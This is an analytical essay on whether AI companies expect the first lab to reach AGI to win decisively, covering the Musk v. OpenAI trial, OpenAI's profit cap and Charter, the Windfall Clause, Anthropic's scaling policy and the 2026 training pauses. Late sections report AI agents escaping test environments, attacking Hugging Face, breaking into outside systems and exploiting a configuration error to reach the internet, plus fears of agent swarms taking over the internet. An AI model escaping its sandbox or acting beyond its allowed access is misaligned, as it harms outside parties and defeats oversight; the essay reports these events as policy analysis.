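To raise billions, OpenAI created a company in 2019 that could offer investors a capped profit, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between then and 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Field quotes an October 2020 message in which Altman, still worried about DeepMind, told Musk there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". OpenAI's founders had created the lab to stop one large company from controlling AGI, but it now depended on Microsoft. By May 2023, Musk was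 worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

Musk's 0% estimate assumed that OpenAI's resources would stay the same, so OpenAI's later success doesn't refute it. But that success is evidence against the idea that Google's lead in 2018 was permanent, since OpenAI caught up with money and a few years' work. Someone who believes the first company to reach AGI wins could reply that Google's lead was in ordinary AI research, and that a lead in AGI would be different.

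### What the trial added

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Some of the exhibits show how worry about Google's lead led him to try to weaken OpenAI, the lab he had helped found to oppose Google. In February 2018, around the time Musk left OpenAI's board, Zilis texted him that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis down meaningfully. In the same conversation, he said he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla.

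That November, Musk told Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the video game company Valve, that OpenAI couldn't muster the resources to be "an effective counterweight" to Google. He hoped Tesla had "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". This fits poorly with a winner-takes-all race, because a company in second place can keep the leader honest only if it still has some power. Musk seems to have moved between the two ideas without choosing one. In March 2026, he posted that Tesla would be "one of the companies to make AGI", which suggests he expected more than one company to make it.

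The testimony revealed less about AGI. Altman told the court he felt that Musk "had abandoned us" and jeopardized the mission, according to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" and described the case as a contest over which man to believe.

On 18 May, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's original mission, so the verdict is not evidence of what the founders believed.

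Both sides had reasons to publish emails about the threat from Google. Musk presented himself as the donor to a charity meant to keep AGI out of the wrong hands. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had himself pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). An email in which a founder wrote that Google would probably handle AGI quite well would have helped neither side, so it means little that none came out.

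OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking snippets from Brockman's private journal. OpenAI had itself blacked out a name when it published Musk's email of December 2018, in which he wrote that "humanity's future" was in that person's hands. The index of trial documents at Tech Emails gives the name as "Demis". The founders also didn't write everything down. In December 2018, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but said he would "prefer not to put either of those in email".

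Although lawyers selected the emails, the founders did write them. Their fear of DeepMind appears from 2015 to 2020 in messages about pay, chips, shares and staff, years before any lawsuit, so it is hard to dismiss as publicity. There is much less evidence that they expected the winner's lead to be permanent. They wrote about dictatorship and irrelevance, but hardly ever about how long a rival would need to catch up.

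### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left at the end of 2020. In 2021, he and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic with several other former OpenAI employees. TechCrunch attributed the split to a disagreement over OpenAI's increasingly commercial focus.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Amodei denied that he had left OpenAI because of its deal with Microsoft, and pointed out that he had helped to commercialize its language model GPT-3. He said the disagreement was about how to develop powerful AI with enough care, and that it is more productive to pursue your own vision than to argue with someone else's. In 2023, he had told Fortune that his group at OpenAI believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that the models also needed safety work.

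These accounts can be reconciled. If models improve with computing power, any lab that wants to stay competitive needs a great deal of money, so people who disliked OpenAI's commercial turn would soon face the same pressure in a company of their own. Amodei gave both interviews years after leaving OpenAI, when Anthropic was competing with it for customers and staff, so they are weaker evidence of his motives than an email from 2020 would be.

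### A forecast for investors

In April 2023, TechCrunch described an investor presentation in which Anthropic planned to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. The company wanted to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on building a model ten times more capable than the best then available. It thought that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and told investors that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards.

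This is nearly the decisive-prize belief. Anthropic claimed that the prize was enormous and that the lead would last, but it wrote about *companies*, in the plural. It predicted a small group of leaders that nobody else could join, without claiming that the first of them would beat the rest. A firm that believes this has to hurry to get into the group, but it has less to fear from being second within it.

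The forecast also helped Anthropic raise money, because it gave investors a reason not to wait. So the deck, like the leaders' public statements, is weak evidence of what Anthropic's founders believed. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek lends the forecast some support, since he expected rising costs to force out poorer labs. But a forecast like this can speed up a race even if the people making it have doubts, as long as it convinces investors to fund them. Whether it came true depends on how quickly later entrants have matched the leaders.

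### The case for careful people at the frontier

Anthropic has defended its existence with an argument much like the one in Altman's first email to Musk. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not we do.
2. The labs at the frontier will have the most influence over how safe it is, because they can study the most capable models and set an example for others.
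3. We would be more careful than the labs that would otherwise be there.
4. Our joining won't make the others so much faster or more careless that it cancels out the benefit.

Altman asserted the first premise and implied the third when he wrote that someone other than Google should go first. The fourth is the most doubtful, because every lab founded on this argument adds a competitor, even though its founders may sincerely regard themselves as the careful ones. Fear of Google led to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI's direction led to the founding of Anthropic. In February 2023, Musk explained his public attacks on OpenAI by telling Altman that "the fate of civilization is at stake", as Fortune (2026) reports. By OpenAI's account, he started xAI the next month.

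Some made-up numbers show what the fourth premise requires. Suppose that the existing labs have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if one of them reaches AGI first. A new lab carries half that risk and has a one-in-three chance of winning. If nobody else changes their behaviour, the new lab cuts the overall risk to about 8.3%. But if the extra competition raises the other labs' risk above 12.5%, the new lab has made the world more dangerous by joining, even though it is the safest one in the race. (This assumes that the new lab stays as careful as it planned to be.)

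If the first company to reach AGI decides everything, it matters a great deal that this company is careful. But its rivals also have more to lose by coming second, so a new competitor, even a careful one, gives them a stronger reason to cut corners. If the winner's lead lasts only a few months, a careful lab gains less influence by being first, but it also does less harm by competing.

A new lab takes people from the old ones, so not all of its work adds to the total effort. Sutskever had left Google to help start OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with their knowledge of large language models. Those researchers might have made the original leader faster if they had stayed. But the emails about counteroffers and higher pay suggest that the leaders respond by spending more to keep their people, and that the newcomer also spends more to hire them.

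Anthropic's founders have two main replies. Amodei calls the first a "race to the top", in which a lab adopts a good safety practice and its competitors feel pressure to copy it. This could make the other labs safer. In the example above, their risk would fall below 10% when the new lab joins. It works only if customers, employees or governments reward the practice, because a rival that fears losing everything won't otherwise copy a precaution that slows it down.

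The second reply is that a frontier lab can avoid pushing the frontier forward. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, says the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off a race anyway. This supports the first premise, but it also suggests that one lab's restraint achieves little by itself. A month after *Core Views* was published, TechCrunch described Anthropic's plan to build a model ten times more capable than any rival's. Anthropic was asking investors for billions, so it presumably intended to release the model.

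## Contracts and company structures written for an enormous AGI prize

Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI and a group of researchers at Oxford wrote four commitments that would matter only if AGI turned out to be enormously valuable. For example, a company that promises to give away everything it earns above a trillion dollars gives up money only if it earns more than that. The commitments a company agrees to, and when it asks to get out of them, are therefore some evidence of how large a prize it expects. Three of the four were OpenAI's own, and by the spring of 2026 it had dropped two of them and left the third out of its new principles.

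### A cap of 100 times

In March 2019, OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company that could take money from investors but that the original nonprofit controlled. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The cap worked as follows:

1. Each investor or employee agreed a limit on their returns with OpenAI in advance.
2. Investors in the first round could earn up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.
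3. Anything a stake earned beyond its limit went to the nonprofit.

TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, on which the investor keeps returns up to $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the rest. If the stake earned $50 billion, the nonprofit would get $49 billion.

OpenAI expected to pass the caps by a wide margin. It wrote that success would generate "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes Altman as saying in 2020 that OpenAI could maybe "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". A light cone is everywhere that a signal sent from here could ever reach. Even with the "maybe", Altman's statement is closer to the full decisive-prize belief than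 anything in his later interviews.

How much an investor gave up by accepting the cap depended on how large a return they thought was possible. Suppose an investor thinks a $10 million stake has a 1% chance of earning $10 billion and will otherwise earn nothing. Without the cap, the stake is worth $100 million on average. With returns capped at $1 billion, it is worth $10 million, which is what it cost. An investor who expects to earn at most $500 million loses nothing by accepting the cap.

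The cap also had a safety purpose. According to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it was meant to remove any incentive for the company to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. In the notation used earlier, the cap lowers W, the payoff for winning. If winning would bring investors 10,000 times their money and losing would bring nothing, a shortcut that adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning is worth 1,000 times their stake. With the cap, it is worth 10 times their stake, which is a much weaker incentive but still a substantial one. A leader who feared Google or wanted power also had as much reason to hurry as before.

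In 2019 the cap looked too high to matter, since very few investments ever return 100 times their cost. TechCrunch reported a worry that the restructuring would make OpenAI no different from other AI startups. By 2025 the cap had begun to look too low. A reader discussing *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* pointed out that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its new valuation of $300 billion would already have taken the first investors to their limit, though the sale of new shares along the way would have left them somewhat short of it. Google had been worth more than twice as much in 2018, and it had plenty of competitors. The cap was meant for an enormous AGI prize, but it was starting to limit returns at a valuation that an ordinary technology giant could reach.

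OpenAI may have tried to loosen the cap before then. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would exceed 1,000 times within 13 years.

### A promise to help the winner

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". When it set up the capped-profit company a year later, it added that it would merge with such a project even if its investors got less money or none.

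This promise makes sense for people who think the first AGI will decide a great deal and who care more about how it goes than about who builds it. Under the Charter, OpenAI's mission is fulfilled if its work helps someone else succeed. For people who hold this view, coming second to a trustworthy rival is nearly as good as winning, so W − L is close to zero and they have hardly any reason to cut corners.

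There is no public record of OpenAI acting on the promise. It came nearest to a merger in November 2023, when its board fired Altman and approached Amodei about combining OpenAI with Anthropic, but the companies stayed separate. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, linked the approach to the board's search for a new chief executive, which is different from conceding a race. According to Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the idea.

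The wording of OpenAI's promise makes it easy to avoid. If Amodei's January 2025 forecast of 2026 or 2027 was right, Anthropic arguably had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. But OpenAI could reply that it was just as close, or that Anthropic was not value-aligned, and OpenAI named no one else to judge. The promise works best when one careful lab is clearly ahead. When several labs are level, no particular lab has to stop, and that is when each has the most to gain from a shortcut.

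The promise still exists on paper. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required OpenAI's restructured company to adopt the Charter as its principles. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the requirement but noted that OpenAI had not put the promise in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have been legally binding.

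Six months later, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* only that OpenAI expected periods when it would "need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman didn't go that far, since he didn't say that the new principles replaced the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. But OpenAI would probably have mentioned the promise to step aside if it expected to act on it.

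### What Microsoft would have lost

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling "any technology short of A.G.I." (Fortune, 2019). So if OpenAI built AGI, Microsoft would have no right to sell it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a broader effect, in which AGI would cancel Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI was licensing its pre-AGI technology to pay for AGI.

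The 2019 arrangement was a good deal for Microsoft if AGI was far away, but a bad one if Microsoft's money helped build it within a few years. It also gave OpenAI, which had the right to declare AGI, a reason to do so early. The Charter's loose definition of AGI would have left a lot of room for legal dispute between the two companies.

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a more measurable definition of AGI. According to documents that The Information obtained and Willison quotes second-hand, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Microsoft would therefore lose its rights only once OpenAI could afford to pay those investors in full.

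The $100 billion figure is hard to reconcile with some accounts of the cap. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* says that Microsoft could earn up to 100 times its initial investment. At that multiple, Microsoft's first $1 billion would use up the whole $100 billion, leaving nothing for the other investors. Fortune reported in 2019 that Microsoft wasn't part of the round with the 100-times cap, which suggests that Microsoft's cap was lower.

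Whatever the exact caps are, $100 billion is small for a decisive prize. It is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, and OpenAI could take many years to earn it. A company could meet this definition of AGI by earning that much and still have several equally rich competitors.

The two companies rewrote the terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026:

| Terms | Who decides that OpenAI has AGI? | What does Microsoft lose? |
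|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI | The right to sell AGI, and perhaps its other rights too |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, once its systems can generate about $100 billion in profit | The same |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an independent panel of experts agrees | Exclusive rights, a share of revenue, and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody needs to | Nothing in the published terms |

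Under the October version of the agreement, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone declared that AGI had been reached, Microsoft had to stay within limits on computing power, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. These limits were well above what existing systems used.

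On 27 February 2026, the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. Exactly two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, both took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. When Brockman said that September that he personally thought AGI had arrived, it no longer mattered to Microsoft's payments. (Under the 2019 terms, the lawyers would have asked him to stop talking.)

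### The Windfall Clause

The most general of these commitments came from the Oxford researchers. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, and do so before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The obligation works like an income tax, with rates that depend on the company's profits as a share of everything the world produces that year:

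| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is projected to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion ($464 billion). In total it would owe $488.12 billion, or a little under 10% of its profit.

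The Windfall Clause is mainly a way of sharing the prize after someone has won it, and it wouldn't do much to slow a race. It takes at most half of any extra dollar, because O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to always have a reason to earn more. A shortcut worth 10 units to the company in the example would still be worth about 9 after the donation. OpenAI's cap was much stricter, since an investor who had reached it gained nothing from further profits.

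O'Keefe and colleagues argued that signing the clause would be cheap. They imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning these profits from 2060 onwards. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they put the expected cost of its promise at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. A simple calculation at 10% gives a figure closer to $1 billion, which doesn't affect their point. They compared the clause to Facebook's grant of stock options to Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth about $100 million. The options seemed reasonable then, and he later made over $5 billion from them.

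But the promise becomes expensive once the prize looks close. If a company sees a 50% chance of the same profits starting in five years, and world output is the same as in the example, the plain calculation gives an expected cost of about $1.7 trillion, around 1,500 times the earlier figure. A company that waits to sign until it is more confident that AGI will be valuable will therefore face a higher expected cost.

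No AI company is known to have signed the clause, including OpenAI, whose email address O'Keefe used on the paper. *Democratising AI* (2023) still described it as a proposal that firms could adopt voluntarily. The simplest explanation is indifference, because a firm that doubts it will ever earn $268 billion a year has nothing to lose by signing but little reason to bother. O'Keefe and colleagues also admitted that a signatory might escape through contractual loopholes or clever accounting, so even a signature would have been limited evidence of a firm's commitment.

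### "One dominant AGI effort"

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure with one in which everyone had ordinary stock. In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published that day, Altman wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but argued that it no longer did now that there were "many great AGI companies".

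Altman directly tied the cap to the idea that one company would take most of the prize, but he gave this explanation six years after OpenAI adopted the cap. In 2019 OpenAI said that it needed billions of dollars and wanted most of the value to benefit everyone, and it worried about a competitive race. It didn't say that it expected one lab to dominate.

His reason also doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted to remove the cap. Competition might mean that the public would lose little without it. But if many companies share the profits, an investor in any one of them is less likely to earn 100 times their money, so investors also have less to gain from removing the cap.

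OpenAI's need for money better explains why it changed its structure. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, and that those who did invest had done so on the condition that it would soon change. The $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt if the company didn't convert to a more traditional structure, according to The Conversation. Investors could reportedly demand back a total of $26.6 billion from the last two rounds, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions*. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

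OpenAI told its employees that there were many great AGI companies, but its lawyers warned the attorney general of a serious risk that AGI would end up "in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities". They pointed to the billions that xAI, Meta and Google were spending. Each claim suited its audience, though both could be true if several companies are competing now and only the richest will survive.

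OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got 26% of the new company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft got 27%. Investors could now earn unlimited returns (*OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*), and the Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. In return it also got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI didn't disclose how many shares.

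The new arrangement leaves the Foundation much better off if OpenAI merely becomes very rich, but probably much worse off if OpenAI wins the kind of prize that the caps were written for. OpenAI never published the caps, but suppose they allowed investors and employees to earn $1 trillion in total, and that the nonprofit owned 2% of the company below that level, as reports from 2023 suggested. If OpenAI makes $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $20 billion under the old arrangement and $260 billion under the new one. If OpenAI makes $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets about $9 trillion under the old arrangement and $2.6 trillion plus the value of the warrant under the new one.

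The Foundation also lost its right to govern AGI. OpenAI had earlier said it reserved AGI for the nonprofit, which could have decided not to sell it. The Foundation can still halt a model's release on safety grounds, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. It also raised the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, which a long delay for safety could prevent.

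### Promises that became expensive

OpenAI made these promises when it gave up little by making them, and dropped or loosened them as its leaders began to say AGI was near. A cynical reading is that it gave away a prize it didn't expect to win, then took it back when winning looked possible. The arithmetic of the Windfall Clause shows why any self-interested company would be tempted to do this. On that reading, the restructuring is evidence that OpenAI and its investors had come to expect a larger prize.

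However, the cap made OpenAI harder to invest in from the start, and by 2024 it was driving investors away. Investors also had ordinary reasons to want it gone. They prefer shares they understand, and those who joined later probably had caps much lower than 100 times their investment, so they could object without expecting an enormous AGI prize. It is easier to judge whether companies sincerely believe in such a prize from what they spend and what they give up.

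Altman's stated reason is compatible with a larger prize. He could have come to expect more total profit from AGI while becoming less convinced that one company would take it all. That would fit what he told Stratechery two months earlier.

The Microsoft licence suggests that OpenAI did not expect AGI to put it permanently ahead of everyone else. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to let Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, use its models until 2032 even if they were AGI. But OpenAI may have had little choice, since the same deal allowed it to restructure. It also arranged for Microsoft to lose access to its research methods by 2030 at the latest, or sooner if the panel verified AGI. Someone who expected AI to start improving itself would care most about keeping those methods secret, because a rival could use them to build the next model.

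## Do spending and pauses show that the belief is sincere?

In 2026, AI companies committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training for safety reasons. These actions are weaker evidence than they seem about whether the companies' leaders expect a decisive prize, though the spending suggests that they do and the pauses suggest that they don't.

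When a company's leader talks as if AGI will decide everything, there are three main explanations. The leader may sincerely believe it, may be saying it to attract investors, staff or favourable laws, or may believe it partly because it suits them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the third explanation fits Amodei. He accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

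### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. A costly signal is an action that wouldn't be worth taking for someone who didn't hold the belief. Even a large expense is a costly signal only if it is a worse deal for someone who doubts the belief than for someone who holds it.

Suppose a firm in the earlier race for 100 units of profit can spend 5 units on a data centre that raises its chance of finishing first by ten percentage points. That increase is worth 10 units if the firm expects the winner to keep everything, but only 0.4 units if it expects its rival to catch up after four months, so it builds only in the first case. Outsiders who see it build can therefore tell which outcome it expects. But if the firm can also earn 6 units by using the data centre to serve customers, it will build in either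 case, and outsiders can't infer its belief from the construction.

Unlike spending, a pause is evidence against the belief that the first company to reach AGI wins, because a firm that holds this belief would expect to lose more by stopping. The exception is a firm that also thinks continuing would be very dangerous. Executives often express both beliefs, and the same action can be evidence for one and against the other.

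Three tests help to tell the explanations apart:

- Does the leader say the same thing to investors, regulators and the public?
- Will the company lose money or position for the belief?
- What does the company do when the belief becomes inconvenient?

A sincere believer should pass all three tests. Someone who believes what suits them will probably be consistent, but will tend to change their mind when the belief requires them to give something up.

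### What the data centres are for

By December 2025, OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion, according to *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025). Amodei told Kahn that businesses should care about bringing in cash, "not setting cash on fire". Less than a year later, Anthropic had its own compute commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi. (An S-1 is a document a company files with the American securities regulator before it sells shares to the public.) The commitments include at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, by 2029, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

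These are huge sums for a company that took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. But thezvi puts its revenue for the third quarter alone at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. The SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that from its existing customers, though with little left over. If the whole $800 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe $80 billion a year, so it would have to keep growing, though not to defeat every competitor.

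In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave investors an ordinary business reason for heavy spending. He said the risk of underinvesting was much greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Google could find other uses for spare capacity. That reasoning holds even if four companies end up sharing the market. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that year that Google's co-founder Larry Page had "evidently" told colleagues he would rather go bankrupt than lose the AI race. This is hearsay, and Page had not run the company since 2019. If Page did say it, he was describing something much closer to the decisive-prize belief, since it would not be sensible to risk bankruptcy for a four-month lead.

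The timing of the spending is more informative than its size. A company responding to demand buys capacity as its sales grow, whereas one betting on AGI buys it well before. Anthropic looks more like the former. In 2025 it spent less than its larger rivals and told investors that it would break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI. OpenAI's spending ran further ahead of its sales, so it was making a bigger bet on future growth. Even so, expecting enormous growth supports only the claim about the size of the prize.

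Choosing products for their contribution to AGI is slightly better evidence of sincerity. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, told Kahn that the company would make versions of Claude for particular professions only if they helped solve some aspect of general intelligence or sped up progress towards superhuman AI. A company that only wanted sales would have no such rule. But Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, met the condition and also sold extremely well, so the company had not yet had to choose between the rule and sales.

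### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It promised to pause development if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready, which could have become very expensive. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and will add stronger measures only if other companies do so too or if it has a clear lead.

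Someone who expects a decisive prize would ask for a clear lead, because a lab six months ahead can spend three months on safety and still finish first, but a lab level with its rivals can't. However, the condition also makes sense for a company that is only worried about losing customers. Like OpenAI's promise to help a rival that got close to AGI, it requires little of a lab that is level with its competitors.

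Anthropic says some safeguards only make sense if everyone adopts them. It argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) also blamed slow government action and tests that couldn't clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger level. It cited a report that described one of the highest security standards, designed to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model, as "currently not possible".

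The old promise was also weaker than many people thought, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. The promise gave Anthropic a reason to overlook signs that a model was dangerous, since acknowledging them might have meant stopping. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause under the old policy. On balance, they preferred that it back away from the promise openly rather than leave in place a commitment that nobody would keep.

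Anthropic did keep the safeguards it had put in place, which it had found it could sustain. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk, including the risk from some models that Anthropic uses only internally. So Anthropic's concern about danger affected what it did, but only up to the point where acting on it might have meant losing its place in the race. One would expect this from people whose interests have shaped their convictions, but also from sincere people who think that a careful lab in second place can't do much good.

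### Stopping for eleven days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that the pause lasted a little over two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

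OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the security holes they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

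A company that expected the winner to take all could still have had reason to pause. Suppose that pausing for 11 days cut its chance of finishing first from 50% to 48%. If finishing first is worth 100 units, the pause lowers the company's expected gain by 2 units. If a rival would catch up within four months, so that finishing first is worth only 4 units, the pause lowers it by 0.08. The company that expects a decisive prize therefore gives up 25 times as much by pausing, but it should still pause if it expects accidents to cause a loss of more than 2 units should it carry on. A company whose AI had recently attacked another business could easily expect a loss that large.

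A believer might also pause if it would lose little ground, or if it expected rivals to follow. The first explanation seems more likely for OpenAI. It did call the competitive loss "real", but 11 days is less than a tenth of a four-month lead. The second fits less well, because OpenAI complained in its November statement that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards.

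The companies may also have paused for commercial reasons that don't depend on any belief about AGI, just as airlines ground their planes after a crash. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could sue or stop being a customer. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, made this argument about both companies. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes, he wrote that after Hugging Face it was "simply good business" to trade some raw power for reliability.

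The pauses of 2026 show that OpenAI and Anthropic would accept a short delay to fix an obvious problem, which nearly any theory of their motives predicts. A six-month pause would be much more informative if there were no recent accident to explain it and a rival was visibly pulling ahead.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to develop new capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet. His plan had three steps:

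1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately. It would take the other steps only if others did too, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing could provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Someone who expected a decisive prize could agree to this, because an equal slowdown wouldn't change anyone's chance of winning. Anthropic also wouldn't have to slow down if others refused, and President Trump soon did. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes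 him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins."

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from antitrust rules, which forbid many agreements between competitors. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." (Musk had also signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023, the year he started xAI.)

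Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead". He argued that their companies could slow down without anyone's permission because they had a duopoly at the frontier and, by their own account, a widening lead. This is a good reply to the worry about smaller competitors, but it does less to address the worry that Anthropic and OpenAI have about each other, because a large lead over third place doesn't keep either company from falling behind the other.

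Other critics think the plan is meant to protect the companies already in front. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established firms could afford the rules Amodei wants. It also questions the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei named, because one of METR's funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Karpf expects underpaid evaluators with desks at Anthropic to apply for jobs there. Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. This is a small sacrifice for Anthropic, about 0.3% of its revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales.

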